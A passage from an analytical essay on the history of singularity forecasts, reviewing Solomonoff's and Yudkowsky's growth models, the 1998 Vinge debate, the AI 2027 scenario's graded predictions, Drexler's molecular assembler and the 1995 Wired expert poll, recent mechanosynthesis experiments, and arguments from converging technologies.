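Here c is the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines together, with the human community set at 1. The amount of computing that a dollar buys is x, and R is the yearly spending on machine researchers. In the first equation, a fixed budget adds researchers more quickly as computing gets cheaper. In the second, a larger community makes computing cheaper more quickly. Solomonoff chose the constant A so that the human community alone would halve the price every four years, which means that a community twice as large would halve it in two. Combining the equations gives

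dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

The square makes this hyperbolic growth, so c reaches infinity at a finite date for any budget above zero.

He supposed that ten thousand machines, enough to match the human community, would cost $100 million, and that someone would spend $10 million a year on them. The community's size then reaches infinity after about 11 years. With ten times the budget this takes less than five years, and with a tenth of the budget it takes about 21. At $10 million a year, the community takes a little over five years to double, but near the end it grows from ten times its original size to a hundred times in roughly one year.

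The same figures imply a calendar date. Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to a brain cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand machines would have cost $100 billion. Halving the price every four years brings that down to about $100 million by 2025, and adding another 11 years gives about 2036. The date holds only if the software for a machine scientist, which the milestones cover, exists by then.

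Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that an infinity in science usually means the equations are breaking down, and he noted that computing had kept getting cheaper only because engineers kept finding radically new technologies. He claimed growth of at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. In an afterthought, he said his estimate of the cost of a brain might be three to ten times too low. But he added that a large machine whose parts communicated well would be much more productive than the same number of separate scientists, so the errors might cancel.

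Companies now spend more than ten thousand times his $10 million a year on AI computers, and prices have fallen faster than he assumed. But his equations don't apply yet, because they start from machines that can replace a computer scientist. The milestones have also come out of order. He called the general theory the most critical bottleneck, but machines learned to read almost any English text without one. By 2026 AI systems were solving research problems in mathematics, so they have arguably reached the near-human milestone in at least one field, at about the later end of the range he considered more likely.

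### Yudkowsky's four years

Yudkowsky was a teenager when he first posted his essay on the subject in 1996. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*, began by asking what happens if computing speeds double every two years and "computer-based AIs are doing the research". His answer treats the two years as two years of work. Once machines equal people, they take two years to double their own speed. They then think twice as fast, so the next two years of work take one year by the calendar, and the two after that take six months:

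2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 / (1 − 1/2) = 4

Four years after machines match people, computing power is infinite.

He calculated the start of the four years from the speed of existing computers, their doubling time and an estimate of the brain's processing power. AI Impacts lists the result as a singularity in 2021. But the essay's phrase, "the numbers match" in 2021, could also mean that machines equal the brain that year and the series ends in 2025. No singularity occurred in either year.

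The 2021 date probably doesn't go back to 1996, the year usually attached to it. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated Yudkowsky's essay on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technological change, and the version they quoted has computers reaching human level around 2035. Adding the four years that his model allows for self-improvement gives 2039. Version 1.2.5 is from May 2001, so Yudkowsky seems to have moved the date between 1998 and then. If computing speed doubles every two years, a shift of fourteen years corresponds to a factor of about 128 in the estimate of the brain's computing power, or in the speed of the computers he started from. The self-improvement model contributes only four years, so 2021 is mainly a hardware forecast and has all the weaknesses of one.

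When Hanson challenged the calculation, Yudkowsky replied that he had meant it to illustrate positive feedback and that it did not describe a plausible situation. He saw no reason to assume that the doubling would continue forever or that AIs would have exactly the same abilities as people. Yet he called the calculation pessimistic because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought. In the same message he gave a much shorter estimate based on his confidence in his own abilities. He later told readers on his website to treat anything he had written in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name.

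### When the waits add up

The four-year total depends on each doubling taking the same amount of research as the last. Suppose instead that each one takes r times as much. The machines work twice as fast every time, so each wait is r/2 times as long as the one before, and the total is

2 / (1 − r/2) = 4 / (2 − r) years

as long as r is less than 2.

| Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | First four waits, in years | Time to infinity |
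|---|---|---|
| The same | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 4 years |
| 1.5 times | 2, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8 | 8 years |
| 1.9 times | 2, 1.9, 1.8, 1.7 | 40 years |
| Twice | 2, 2, 2, 2 | Never |
| 3 times | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 | Never |

At exactly twice the research, growth is exponential, and the machines' extra speed is just enough to keep the doubling time constant. Above that, progress slows. In the growth equation used for population, k is 1 minus the base-2 logarithm of r, so it is 1 in the top row and 0 in the fourth. A forecaster who doesn't know whether the right figure is 1.5 or 1.9 can't say whether the explosion takes eight years or forty.

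Some evidence about r comes from computer chips. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as much research effort as it had in the early 1970s. The number had doubled about twenty times in between, so each doubling needed roughly 15 percent more research than the one before. With that figure, the formula gives a total of just under five years. Chip research did get harder, but by much less than it would take to stop the series from converging.

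I wouldn't take this as support for a five-year explosion, because besides thinking, the chip companies built increasingly expensive factories and waited for test results. Suppose each doubling in Yudkowsky's original series needs an extra six months of building and testing that faster thinking cannot shorten. The doublings then take 2.5 years, 1.5, 1, 0.75 and so on, but never less than six months. Growth no longer becomes infinite in a finite time, so the series no longer gives a date for a singularity. The technology would eventually double nearly twice a year instead of once every two years, which would still be an extraordinary acceleration.

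### The 1998 discussion of Vinge

*A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998) discusses both kinds of obstacle, research that gets harder and work that cannot be hurried. Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and a two-week debate followed on the Extropians list.

In his own comment, Hanson argued that returns diminish because people make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most useful concepts early, and the value of further schooling eventually falls, even though students have by then learned how to learn. Average IQ scores had risen steadily for most of the century without accelerating. Computers had made engineers much more capable for decades, but Moore's law had not sped up, because the design problems had also become harder. He also thought that a faster mind would cause a single jump in output rather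 than a permanently higher rate of growth.

On the list, Hanson used this to argue against Yudkowsky's calculation. The human population had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in the doubling time of computers, and he doubted that doubling the number of hardware researchers next year would halve the doubling time. The same objection applies to Solomonoff's second equation, which assumes that it would. Earlier in the debate, Hanson had noted that much faster computers had hardly sped up progress in general, and the programmer Hal Finney had answered that there might still be too little computing power to make a significant difference. Damien Sullivan, another list member, pointed out that the loop already existed, since engineers used each generation of chips to design the next. He expected it to keep producing exponential growth and saw no reason for an explosion.

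Max More argued that the outside world would slow down even a very fast mind, which would still have to run experiments and wait for the results, raise money, and work with slower people and organisations. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved. He predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity", with great improvements in intelligence taking years, decades or even centuries.

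Vinge conceded at once that the word "singularity" misleadingly suggests that something becomes infinite, which he had never meant. He hoped for a slow transition because it would be much safer, but he still expected a "superfast" one. His main reason, which Finney quoted on the list, was that people were building devices able to run simulations faster than brains can. This partly answers More. A machine that can simulate a circuit accurately needs to build fewer test circuits, but simulation cannot replace experiment when nobody yet knows the rules to simulate.

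Vinge also offered sceptics a better argument than most of them had made. Under what he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", the maximum possible effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of hardware power would then add the same amount to that maximum. If the growth rate of hardware power were proportional to software effectiveness, hardware's doubling times would keep shrinking but its power would never reach infinity, as in the A log(A) equation, and software would improve only exponentially. Vinge did not claim the law was true. He imagined analysts in 2050 using it to explain why the singularity had never come, after decades of failed attempts to build very large systems. On 15 September 1998, he ranked this sort of failure as the second most likely outcome, behind a very rapid takeoff from networks of many small machines.

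He suggested how to tell which of the two futures was coming. If programmers kept specifying every step of their software, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they turned to less predictable, biological methods for the most powerful machines, the singularity was probably on its way, and within ten or fifteen years people might best describe such systems in animal terms. In 2012, fourteen years later, neural networks began to displace hand-written programs for recognising images. By his test, that counts in favour of the singularity, though it doesn't indicate when it would happen.

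Hanson had hoped to examine a specific claim about speed. He complained that Vinge held dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast the change would come but would not elaborate on or defend them. That seems a little harsh, given the test Vinge had proposed. But nobody in the discussion estimated how quickly research gets harder, so they could not get a date from the argument.

### AI 2027

More recent versions of the argument are mainly about software. Making a new chip requires a factory, but a company can copy a better training method to all its computers almost immediately. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI fully automates coding and then advances to superintelligence during 2027. Unlike Good's and Yudkowsky's versions, *AI 2027* included many predictions that could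 be checked within months.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, scored the first batch in February 2026. They compared each quantity's progress with its path in the scenario and found that overall progress was at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. That figure averaged categories of predictions. Averaging individual predictions gave 75 percent, but they thought that was a worse indicator. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. By July, with more data, their preliminary figure for overall progress was about 75 percent.

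Some of the scenario's predictions were too high and others too low. It predicted that AI systems would solve 85 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, by the middle of 2025, but the best actual score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. The length of coding task that AI can complete with 80 percent reliability, as estimated by the research group METR, grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central projection from the authors' 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had originally published, which contained an error.

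At 65 percent of the scenario's speed, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would start in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Their personal forecasts in February were later still. Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding was 2029, with superintelligence about a year later, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s, with superintelligence about two years later.

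Most of these grades measure how good AI has become or how much money it earns, and both can grow quickly without any self-improvement. The most important measure for an intelligence explosion is how much AI speeds up AI research, which the authors call uplift. They judged that uplift was behind the scenario, mainly because they had lowered their estimate for early 2025. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the scenario's start. It is hard to do better than estimate uplift, because no company can rerun a year of its research without AI and compare the progress.

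People can also overrate uplift by looking only at the tasks AI does best. If programming takes half of a research team's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the team works about 1.8 times as fast. Even if programming became instantaneous, the team would only double its speed, because the other half of the work would take as long as before. The takeoff in *AI 2027* also requires AI to become much better at choosing which experiments to run and at learning from each one, while the computers that run them remain scarce.

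## Experts' dates for nanotechnology in the 1990s

In the 1980s the American engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed the molecular assembler, a programmable machine, too small to see, that would build products by putting individual molecules into position. It would greatly shorten the building and testing that even a very fast mind has to wait for, and many people who expected a singularity counted on it. In 1995 *Wired* published five experts' dates for the first assembler. The dates ran from 2000 to 2025, and all have passed without one being built.

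### What Drexler proposed

Chemists usually make a substance by mixing others in a liquid, where molecules collide at random. An assembler would use a tiny arm to press a reactive molecule against a chosen spot, so that a bond forms only there. Drexler called this mechanosynthesis. *It's a Small, Small World*, a 1995 article in *Reason* about his ideas, describes a household "meat machine" that would turn grass clippings or old bicycle tyres into fresh beef in two hours.

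Charles Platt, whose complaint about AI forecasts Vinge had repeated, surveyed nanotechnology for *Wired* in *Nanotech* (1993). He found Drexler and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle designing an arm of about four million atoms on a computer screen. One arm would take far too long to build anything large, so it would first build another. Those two would build two more, and after thirty doublings there would be about a billion arms.

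Drexler cited the living cell as proof of principle that molecular machines can build other molecules by following a program. Every cell contains ribosomes, which link amino acids into proteins in the order that a copy of its DNA specifies. But ribosomes work in water and make only proteins, and Drexler wanted dry machines that could make diamond and computer parts. He based his case for those machines on calculations, which he presented most fully in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*.

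One calculation answers the common objection that molecules never keep still. Heat makes the tip of an arm wander from its intended position by a typical distance of

σ = √(k_B T / s)

where T is the temperature, k_B is Boltzmann's constant (which converts temperature into energy) and s is the stiffness of the arm. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre wanders by about 0.02 nanometres, or millionths of a millimetre. Two bonded carbon atoms are about 0.15 nanometres apart, so a stiff enough arm could reliably reach the right one.

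According to Platt, even sceptical chemists had to admit that the simulated bearings and gears would work if someone could push the atoms into place. Nobody could do this, and Merkle compared trying it with the microscopes of the time to building "a wristwatch with a sharpened stick". Cells and calculations can show that an assembler breaks no law of physics, but they don't give a date for one, just as birds showed that flight was possible but not when the aeroplane would come.

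### Where 2015 came from

According to the retrospective *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast*, Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation* predicted assemblers in about thirty years, which implies 2016. In June 1992, Senator Al Gore asked him for a forecast at a hearing. Reason reports that Drexler disliked such predictions but had worked out a stock answer, which was that fifteen years "would not be surprising" for major, large-scale applications. That implies 2007, though he may not have thought that date likely.

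His reasoning is clearest in a 1993 statement to *Wired*, which Elon University keeps in a database of predictions. He wrote that trends in miniaturisation pointed to remarkable results around 2015. By then, computer parts would shrink to the size of molecules, and the energy needed to switch one would fall to that of a molecular vibration. A million 1993 supercomputers would fit in a pocket.

Transistors shrank a lot, but not that far. In 2015 the narrowest parts of the best transistors were about 8 nanometres wide, or a few dozen atoms, and neighbouring transistors were much further apart. Switching one still took at least a thousand times the energy of a molecular vibration. The fastest supercomputer of mid-1993 performed about 60 billion operations a second. A good phone in 2026 performs a few trillion, a few dozen times as many.

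Even if the trend in the size of chip parts had held perfectly, it would not have shown when the assembler would be built. The trend gives the year by which parts must reach molecular size for chips to keep improving at the same pace, but not whether anyone will know how to make them. Drexler expected engineers to build such parts from molecules. Instead, chip companies kept finding ways to print smaller patterns with light, and came close to molecular dimensions without placing individual molecules.

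### The Wired poll

In August 1995 *Wired* published five people's forecast dates for five events. Robert Birge was a chemist who made computer memories from a bacterial protein, and Donald Brenner was a materials scientist who simulated the chemistry of carbon. J. Storrs Hall was a computer scientist who later praised Solomonoff's equations. Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, had helped discover buckminsterfullerene, a hollow molecule of sixty carbon atoms, for which he shared a Nobel Prize in 1996. The fifth was Drexler. The dates in the table come from copies of the poll that circulated online, and the averages are rounded to the nearest year.

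| Expert | Molecular assembler | Nanocomputer | Cell repair | Commercial product | Nanotechnology law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birge | 2005 | 2040 | 2030 | 2002 | 1998 |
| Brenner | 2025 | 2040 | 2035 | 2000 | 2036 |
| Drexler | 2015 | 2017 | 2018 | 2015 | 2015 |
| Hall | 2010 | 2010 | 2050 | 2005 | 1995 |
| Smalley | 2000 | 2100 | 2010 | 2000 | 2000 |
| Average | 2011 | 2041 | 2029 | 2004 | 2009 |

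The averages mean very little because only five people gave dates. The dates for the assembler span 25 years, and those for the nanocomputer span 90. Without Smalley's answer of 2100, the average for the nanocomputer falls from 2041 to 2027.

The experts also seem to have meant different things by the same terms. Smalley expected cell repair ninety years before the nanocomputer, although the repair machines Drexler described would need tiny computers to control them. Birge, Brenner and Hall each expected a commercial product before the assembler, so they must have been thinking of products that did not need one. Drexler gave 2015 for the assembler, the product and the law, which suggests that he counted only things made by an assembler as nanotechnology products.

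These five were not a fair sample of scientific opinion either. The poll did not include the chemist Kurt Mislow, who told Reason that nanotechnology was "like science fiction", or Calvin Quate, an electrical engineer at Stanford, who thought nobody should take Drexler seriously. Smalley, who was polled, called himself a fan and had given Drexler's books to the governors of his university, so his answer and Drexler's were hardly independent.

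A later survey of senior engineers had a better design because it asked whether an event was likely as well as when it would happen. Foresight Institute's *IEEE Fellows make nanotechnology timing predictions* reports that 38.5 percent thought molecular self-assembly was unlikely to become a common way of building computer chips, and 26 percent thought it likely. A table of dates alone leaves out such doubts, because people who expect something never to happen can't give a year for it.

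### From assemblers to superhuman intelligence

People who expected a singularity thought that assemblers would build nanocomputers powerful enough to run AI, and that AI would then design machines that could enter the body and repair its cells. Cell repair seemed to need AI because a repair machine would have to recognise damage among many thousands of kinds of molecule. Drexler's dates follow this order, with the assembler in 2015, the nanocomputer in 2017 and cell repair in 2018.

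Drexler's nanocomputer, the middle step in the chain, would have overturned every forecast based on the price of chips. It would have calculated mechanically instead of electronically, using sliding rods one molecule thick with stops that blocked other rods or let them pass. Platt reports Drexler's estimate that a machine slightly larger than a virus could match a personal computer of 1993. If each were 200 nanometres across, a cubic millimetre would hold more than a hundred billion of them. At ten million operations a second each, they would together perform about 10¹⁸ a second, ten thousand times Moravec's 1998 figure for the brain. This ignores the problems of connecting and cooling them, but even with a large allowance for those, a computer of that size would still match his figure for the brain.

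Kurzweil's forecast also depended on nanotechnology, because he expected people to merge with machines through tiny robots in the brain. In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* (2003), he expected molecular assembly to be helping to overcome poverty and disease by the 2020s.

Today's most capable AI systems run on chips that factories print with light. AI turned out not to need the assembler, so forecasts that delayed AI until nanotechnology was ready relied on an unnecessary step. AI has instead begun to help nanotechnology. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that Oak Ridge National Laboratory has developed an AI system that can move individual molecules to build materials.

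### Smalley's change of mind

Smalley had given the earliest date for the assembler, 2000, and later became the best-known opponent of the idea. His date may reflect what he hoped for in 1995, when he told the magazine Reason that the big breakthrough would be to put together two "nanofingers", each made of a carbon nanotube, and pick something up with them like chopsticks. If that was roughly what he meant by an assembler, his date was sensible. In 1999, Philip Kim and Charles Lieber at Harvard University built working nanotube tweezers that could grip objects hundreds of nanometres wide, far larger than a molecule.

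By November 1997 Smalley no longer wanted to give a date. In *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*, Pescovitz asked him when the field would take off, and he answered that there was "no sensible way of telling right now". He said an assembler's fingers would be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to work in the tiny space where a reaction happens. They would also be sticky, because an atom that bonds to a finger may not come off. He estimated that 10 or 20 nearby atoms take part in a typical reaction and that each can move in three directions, so an assembler might have to control 60 separate movements at once. He still thought it could be done with a catalyst or an enzyme (a protein that speeds up a particular reaction) at the end of the finger.

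In *Scientific American* in September 2001, Smalley argued that the assemblers Drexler described were impossible. By then the date he had forecast for one had passed, and the politics of nanotechnology had changed. In April 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy had warned in *Wired* that self-copying machines might endanger humanity. Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, notes that Smalley thought such talk threatened public support for nanotechnology. That concern may explain why he spoke out so strongly, but it doesn't affect whether he was right about the chemistry.

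Baum's article contained four letters between the two men. Drexler first denied that his assemblers had fingers. He said they would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms need no separate fingers because their bonds already hold them together. Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but objected that enzymes work only in water, so a machine that depended on them could never make steel, copper or a crystal of silicon.

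Drexler replied that his factories would use conveyors and arms to bring molecules together, not enzymes or swarms of roaming robots. Unwanted reactions would be rare because the wrong molecules would never meet. If a reaction still gave the wrong product, engineers could change the position or the molecules, or choose another product. Smalley wrote that pushing two molecules together would usually cause some reaction, but not the desired one, and he suspected that very few reactions would work reliably.

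Drexler won the argument about fingers, since Smalley was attacking a design that Drexler had not proposed. Smalley was also wrong about water. *Is the Revolution Real?*, from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, cites work from 1984 showing that many enzymes function in dry solvents, and adds that some work on vapours without any liquid. But Smalley's question about how many reactions would work was fair. Drexler and Merkle could point to computer models of particular reactions, but these were little evidence about others. Only experiments could settle the question, and few had been done when Smalley died in 2005.

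### What chemists can build in 2026

Most of the relevant experiments come from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company with funding from a banknote printer and the Canadian government. Merkle, who told Platt in 1993 that there might be real results in twenty years, is one of its researchers. The company's method adapts the scanning tunnelling microscope, which normally moves a sharp metal tip over a flat surface and measures a tiny electric current between them. Such a tip is hard to use as a tool because researchers rarely know how the atoms at its point are arranged.

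In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) reversed the arrangement by making the moving probe flat and scattering tall, three-legged molecules on the surface beneath it. Each molecule serves as a sharp tip of known structure and can also react with the probe, where the construction takes place. They tried to pull single hydrogen atoms off the probe without applying a voltage and succeeded in 27 of 28 trials.

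In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) went on to build structures from pairs of carbon atoms. They first removed two hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface to leave a reactive spot, then stripped a protective iodine atom from one of the tall molecules to expose a carbon pair. With the voltage at zero, they brought the pair and the reactive spot together in steps of 0.05 nanometres until a bond formed. When they pulled back, the carbon pair stayed on the silicon. They repeated this to make an X of nine pairs (18 atoms), and added further pairs to existing ones to make short chains.

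A pattern of two four-carbon chains takes four of these transfers, which succeeded 93, 97, 92 and 84 percent of the time. The chance of completing all four without a mistake is therefore about 70 percent, which is too low for building larger objects. Drexler and Merkle's arm has four million atoms. A machine that placed them one at a time would need an error rate of about one in six million to have an even chance of finishing without a mistake. It could be less accurate if it were able to find and correct its mistakes.

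Drexler's advice to change the molecules when a reaction goes wrong has held up well. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) found that on bare silicon, one tool left its carbon pair behind in only 54 percent of attempts and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. They then made a version with shorter legs and carbon in place of a single germanium atom. It removed a silicon atom in all 63 trials at 4 kelvin and all 100 trials at 77 kelvin. Neither tool has fingers, and both work in a vacuum, where Smalley doubted that such precise chemistry was possible.

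His list is still short, though. The company's three papers demonstrate the removal of hydrogen, the removal of silicon and the addition of carbon pairs, all at very low temperatures. The cryonics movement hopes that molecular machines will one day repair frozen bodies. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, a commentary from that movement, points out that Drexler never denied the need for many reactions, error correction and automation. But he and the others in the poll gave dates for a machine with all three.

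Chemists who work in liquids have built much larger structures. In 2006 Paul Rothemund at the California Institute of Technology showed how to fold a long strand of DNA into almost any flat shape by adding about two hundred short strands that pin it together. Laboratories now make three-dimensional shapes this way, billions at a time, and use them to hold other molecules in chosen places. However, these structures are soft, and researchers assemble them in water, much as Smalley said precise chemistry would require.

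The nearest thing to a working assembler may be a machine that David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester described in 2013. A ring-shaped molecule travels along a molecular track, picks up three amino acids in order and joins them. It does the job of a ribosome, but far more slowly. The track sets the order of the amino acids, so making a different product means making a different machine.

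### How the dates turned out

The poll's answers can be scored by Drexler's strict definition, which requires an assembler, or by the loosest plausible reading of the poll's wording.

| Event | Dates passed by December 2026 | In Drexler's sense | In a loose sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular assembler | All five | Not built | Leigh's machine, 2013 |
| Nanocomputer | 2010 and 2017 | Not built | Nanotube computer, 2013 |
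| Cell repair | 2010 and 2018 | Not achieved | Gene editing |
| Commercial product | All five | None | Around 2000 |
| Nanotechnology law | All but 2036 | None | 2003 |

All five dates for the assembler were wrong in the sense that mattered to singularity forecasts. Drexler's supporters blame a lack of money. By the early 2000s the American government was giving researchers almost a billion dollars a year for nanotechnology, according to the historian W. Patrick McCray, but the Foresight Institute complained that none of it went directly to molecular manufacturing. Lack of money is a reasonable excuse for Merkle, whose forecast of twenty years depended on the right decisions being made, but a weaker one for the dates in the poll, which had no conditions. *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* reconsiders an earlier belief that fear of a hostile group working on nanotechnology would have produced it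 by now.

Hall, whose date was 2010, still argues in Works in Progress' *Nanotechnology's spring* that such machine parts would work under ordinary physics and chemistry. He may well be right, but that was already the argument in 1992.

Nobody has made a computer the size of a virus. In 2013 engineers at Stanford University built a very simple computer with 178 carbon nanotube transistors, which would satisfy a loose definition, although it was far larger than a cell. On Drexler's definition, the dates forecast by Birge and Brenner (2040) and Smalley (2100) have not yet passed.

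Three of the five dates for cell repair are still to come. Reason's example of a disease that nanotechnology might cure was sickle-cell anaemia, which comes from one wrong amino acid in a blood protein. Doctors can now treat it by editing the patient's genes with tools that biologists adapted from bacteria.

Forecasts of a commercial product were the most accurate, because almost any product could count as nanotechnology. Sunscreens with particles of zinc or titanium oxide less than 100 nanometres across were on sale by about 2000, the year that Brenner and Smalley gave. Officials defined the term just as loosely. McCray records a forecast of a trillion-dollar world market for nanotechnology goods by 2015, and whether it came true depends mostly on whether one counts every phone and computer with a modern chip.

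The United States passed a nanotechnology law in December 2003, three years after Smalley's date and twelve before Drexler's. The law funded research but did not regulate assemblers, because none existed. It also led to a review by the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science. In 2006, eleven years after the experts in the poll gave their dates, the council reported that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient molecular manufacturing might become.

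## Biotechnology and the argument from converging technologies

In the 1990s and early 2000s, many people who expected a singularity argued that genetics, nanotechnology and computing would speed one another up and transform human abilities at roughly the same time, often around 2030. Supporters called these "converging technologies". Progress in several fields at once made an early singularity seem more likely. Whether it should have depends on whether a singularity needs only one of these technologies or all of them, which forecasters often left unclear.

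### Any route or every route

In 1993 Vinge called the number of routes on his list (computers, networks, brain interfaces and biology) "another reason for having confidence that the event will occur". That follows if any one route is enough. Suppose each has a 30 percent chance of succeeding by a certain date, independently of the others. The chance that all four fail is 0.7⁴, or 24 percent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 76 percent. If all four must succeed, the chance of a singularity is 0.3⁴, or less than 1 percent.

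| Number of technologies | One is enough | All are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 percent | 30 percent |
| 2 | 51 percent | 9 percent |
| 3 | 66 percent | 3 percent |
| 4 | 76 percent | 0.8 percent |

The difference is just as large for dates. Three technologies might each have an even chance of arriving by 2030, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of ten years. If any one of them is enough, the singularity has an even chance of arriving by about 2022. If all three are needed, that date moves to about 2038, even though the forecast for each technology is the same.

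These calculations assume that the routes are independent, but Vinge's were not. He noted that the first three all "depend on improvements in computer hardware". If good enough hardware had a 60 percent chance of arriving in time, and each of those three routes then had a 50 percent chance of succeeding, each would have a 30 percent chance overall. The chance that at least one succeeded would be 53 percent, compared with 66 percent if they were independent, and adding more routes that depended on the same hardware could never raise it above 60 percent. Biology was the only route on Vinge's list that might still have made the forecast come true if computers had stopped improving.

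Many supporters of convergence meant something weaker, that each technology would help the others without being necessary to them. But a technology that is unlikely to arrive in time adds little to the chance of another, however much it would help if it did arrive. For example, if AI has a 30 percent chance by some date on its own and 50 percent with the help of molecular assemblers, and assemblers have a 20 percent chance of arriving in time, the overall chance of AI is 34 percent.

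### Forecasts that combined the fields

Vinge thought it very likely that people could reach superhuman intelligence more easily by adding computers to human minds than by building AI from scratch, because human brains already contain solutions to the hardest problems. In July 1996 Chris Winter's team at British Telecom expected an ambitious version of this by 2025, with a chip behind the eye recording everything a person saw, felt and thought. Winter suggested that combining the recording with the person's genes could recreate them. The team estimated that a lifetime of experience would take up 10 terabytes. The capacity of memory chips was growing a hundredfold every decade, and at that rate it would rise from 8 megabytes in 1996 to 8 terabytes thirty years later.

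Storage nearly reached the predicted capacity. By 2025 a memory card the size of a fingernail could hold 2 terabytes. But the trend in memory chips had no bearing on getting thoughts out of a brain, which nobody knew how to do in 1996 or in 2025.

Damien Broderick, an Australian writer, brought the convergence argument to general readers in *The Spike* (1997). The title refers to a near-vertical rise in a graph of progress. Broderick expected AI, nanotechnology, genetics and the copying of minds into computers to cause this rise towards the middle of the twenty-first century. He drew heavily on Vinge, Drexler and Moravec, so his date is not independent evidence for theirs. The physicist Michio Kaku interviewed more than 150 scientists for *Visions*, published the same year, and described computing, biology and quantum physics as three revolutions that reinforce one another. He expected people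 to have a copy of their own DNA sequence by 2020, but he did not predict a singularity.

Some forecasters did not rely on converging technologies. In *Nanotechnology*, an email to a nanotechnology enthusiast, Yudkowsky (1996) dated the singularity to about 2025 from computing alone. He put the brain at 10¹⁷ operations a second and the best computers at 10¹², and assumed that computing speed would double every eighteen months. On those figures, machines would match people in about 2021, and his model of self-improvement added three years. He told the enthusiast that merely human intelligence would be "long gone" before nanotechnology became familiar. He also called his own arguments totally implausible.

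An estimate that More and Kurzweil discussed in 2002 rests on the opposite assumption. More reported that some people expected the end of predictability around 2035, "when AI and nanotechnology are projected to be in full force". This date depends on both technologies, so if each had an even, independent chance by 2035, the chance of both would be only 25 percent. More expected biology to raise human intelligence in the early stages, and thought people would probably achieve very long lives before superhuman intelligence.

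### Joy's warning and Kurzweil's three revolutions

The best-known account of convergence is a warning, *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, traced his alarm to meeting Kurzweil in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998. He argued that engineered organisms, tiny machines and intelligent robots were more dangerous than nuclear weapons in one respect, their ability to copy themselves. He added that a small group with the right knowledge could cause enormous damage without rare materials or large factories. This part of his argument holds even if only one of the three technologies goes wrong.

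Joy's date for intelligent robots, 2030, depended on both computing and molecular electronics. Until 1999 he had expected Moore's law to run into physical limits in about 2010. The physicist Brosl Hasslacher then told him that circuits made from single molecules had become practical, and Joy extended the trend for another thirty years. Doubling every eighteen months over that period would make computers about a million times as powerful. Joy thought this would be enough for the machines that Kurzweil and Moravec described, though he admitted that in his own work he had never felt he was designing an intelligent machine.

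Molecular electronics did not live up to Hasslacher's report. In 2002 Bell Labs found that one of its leading researchers, Jan Hendrik Schön, had made up data, including results for transistors a single molecule thick. Chipmakers stayed with printed silicon and put thousands of processors side by side. On the most generous count, a good graphics card of 2025 performs about a million times as many operations a second as a personal computer of 2000. Joy's forecast for the hardware was therefore about right, although reaching it did not take the molecular electronics he expected.

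Others soon made his warning sound more exact than it was. James John Bell, in The Futurist's *Exploring the 'Singularity'* (2003), wrote that Joy believed humanity had a 30 to 50 percent chance of extinction around 2030. Joy had only quoted the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk at 30 percent or more, and Kurzweil, who gave humanity a better than even chance of "making it through". Joy attached no date to either estimate.

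Kurzweil gave the most complete timetable. In *Reinventing humanity* (The Futurist, 2006), he expected society to feel the full effects of genetics by 2020, the main breakthroughs in nanotechnology to come around 2025, and human-level AI to follow in 2029. He thought genetics would keep people healthy but would not noticeably increase the brain's computing power, and he cited Moravec's view that people with improved DNA would still be "second-class robots".

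Kurzweil compared AI and nanotechnology to the chicken and the egg, since AI could finish designing the assembler, and nanotechnology could supply AI with computers and detailed brain scans. If each needed the finished form of the other, neither would ever arrive. He reasonably assumed instead that partial progress in either field would help both, but he still expected nanotechnology to arrive a few years before AI.

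The dates for different fields agree partly because they come from the same trend, the steady shrinking of machine parts. Joy's 2030 and Kurzweil's 2025 both depend on it, as did Drexler's 2015. In a talk from November 2000, *The 21st Century (2001)*, Kurzweil said that technology was shrinking by a factor of 5.6 in each dimension every decade. By 2006 he had lowered that factor to a little over four. An error in this rate would move several of the "converging" dates at once.

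### The American government's report

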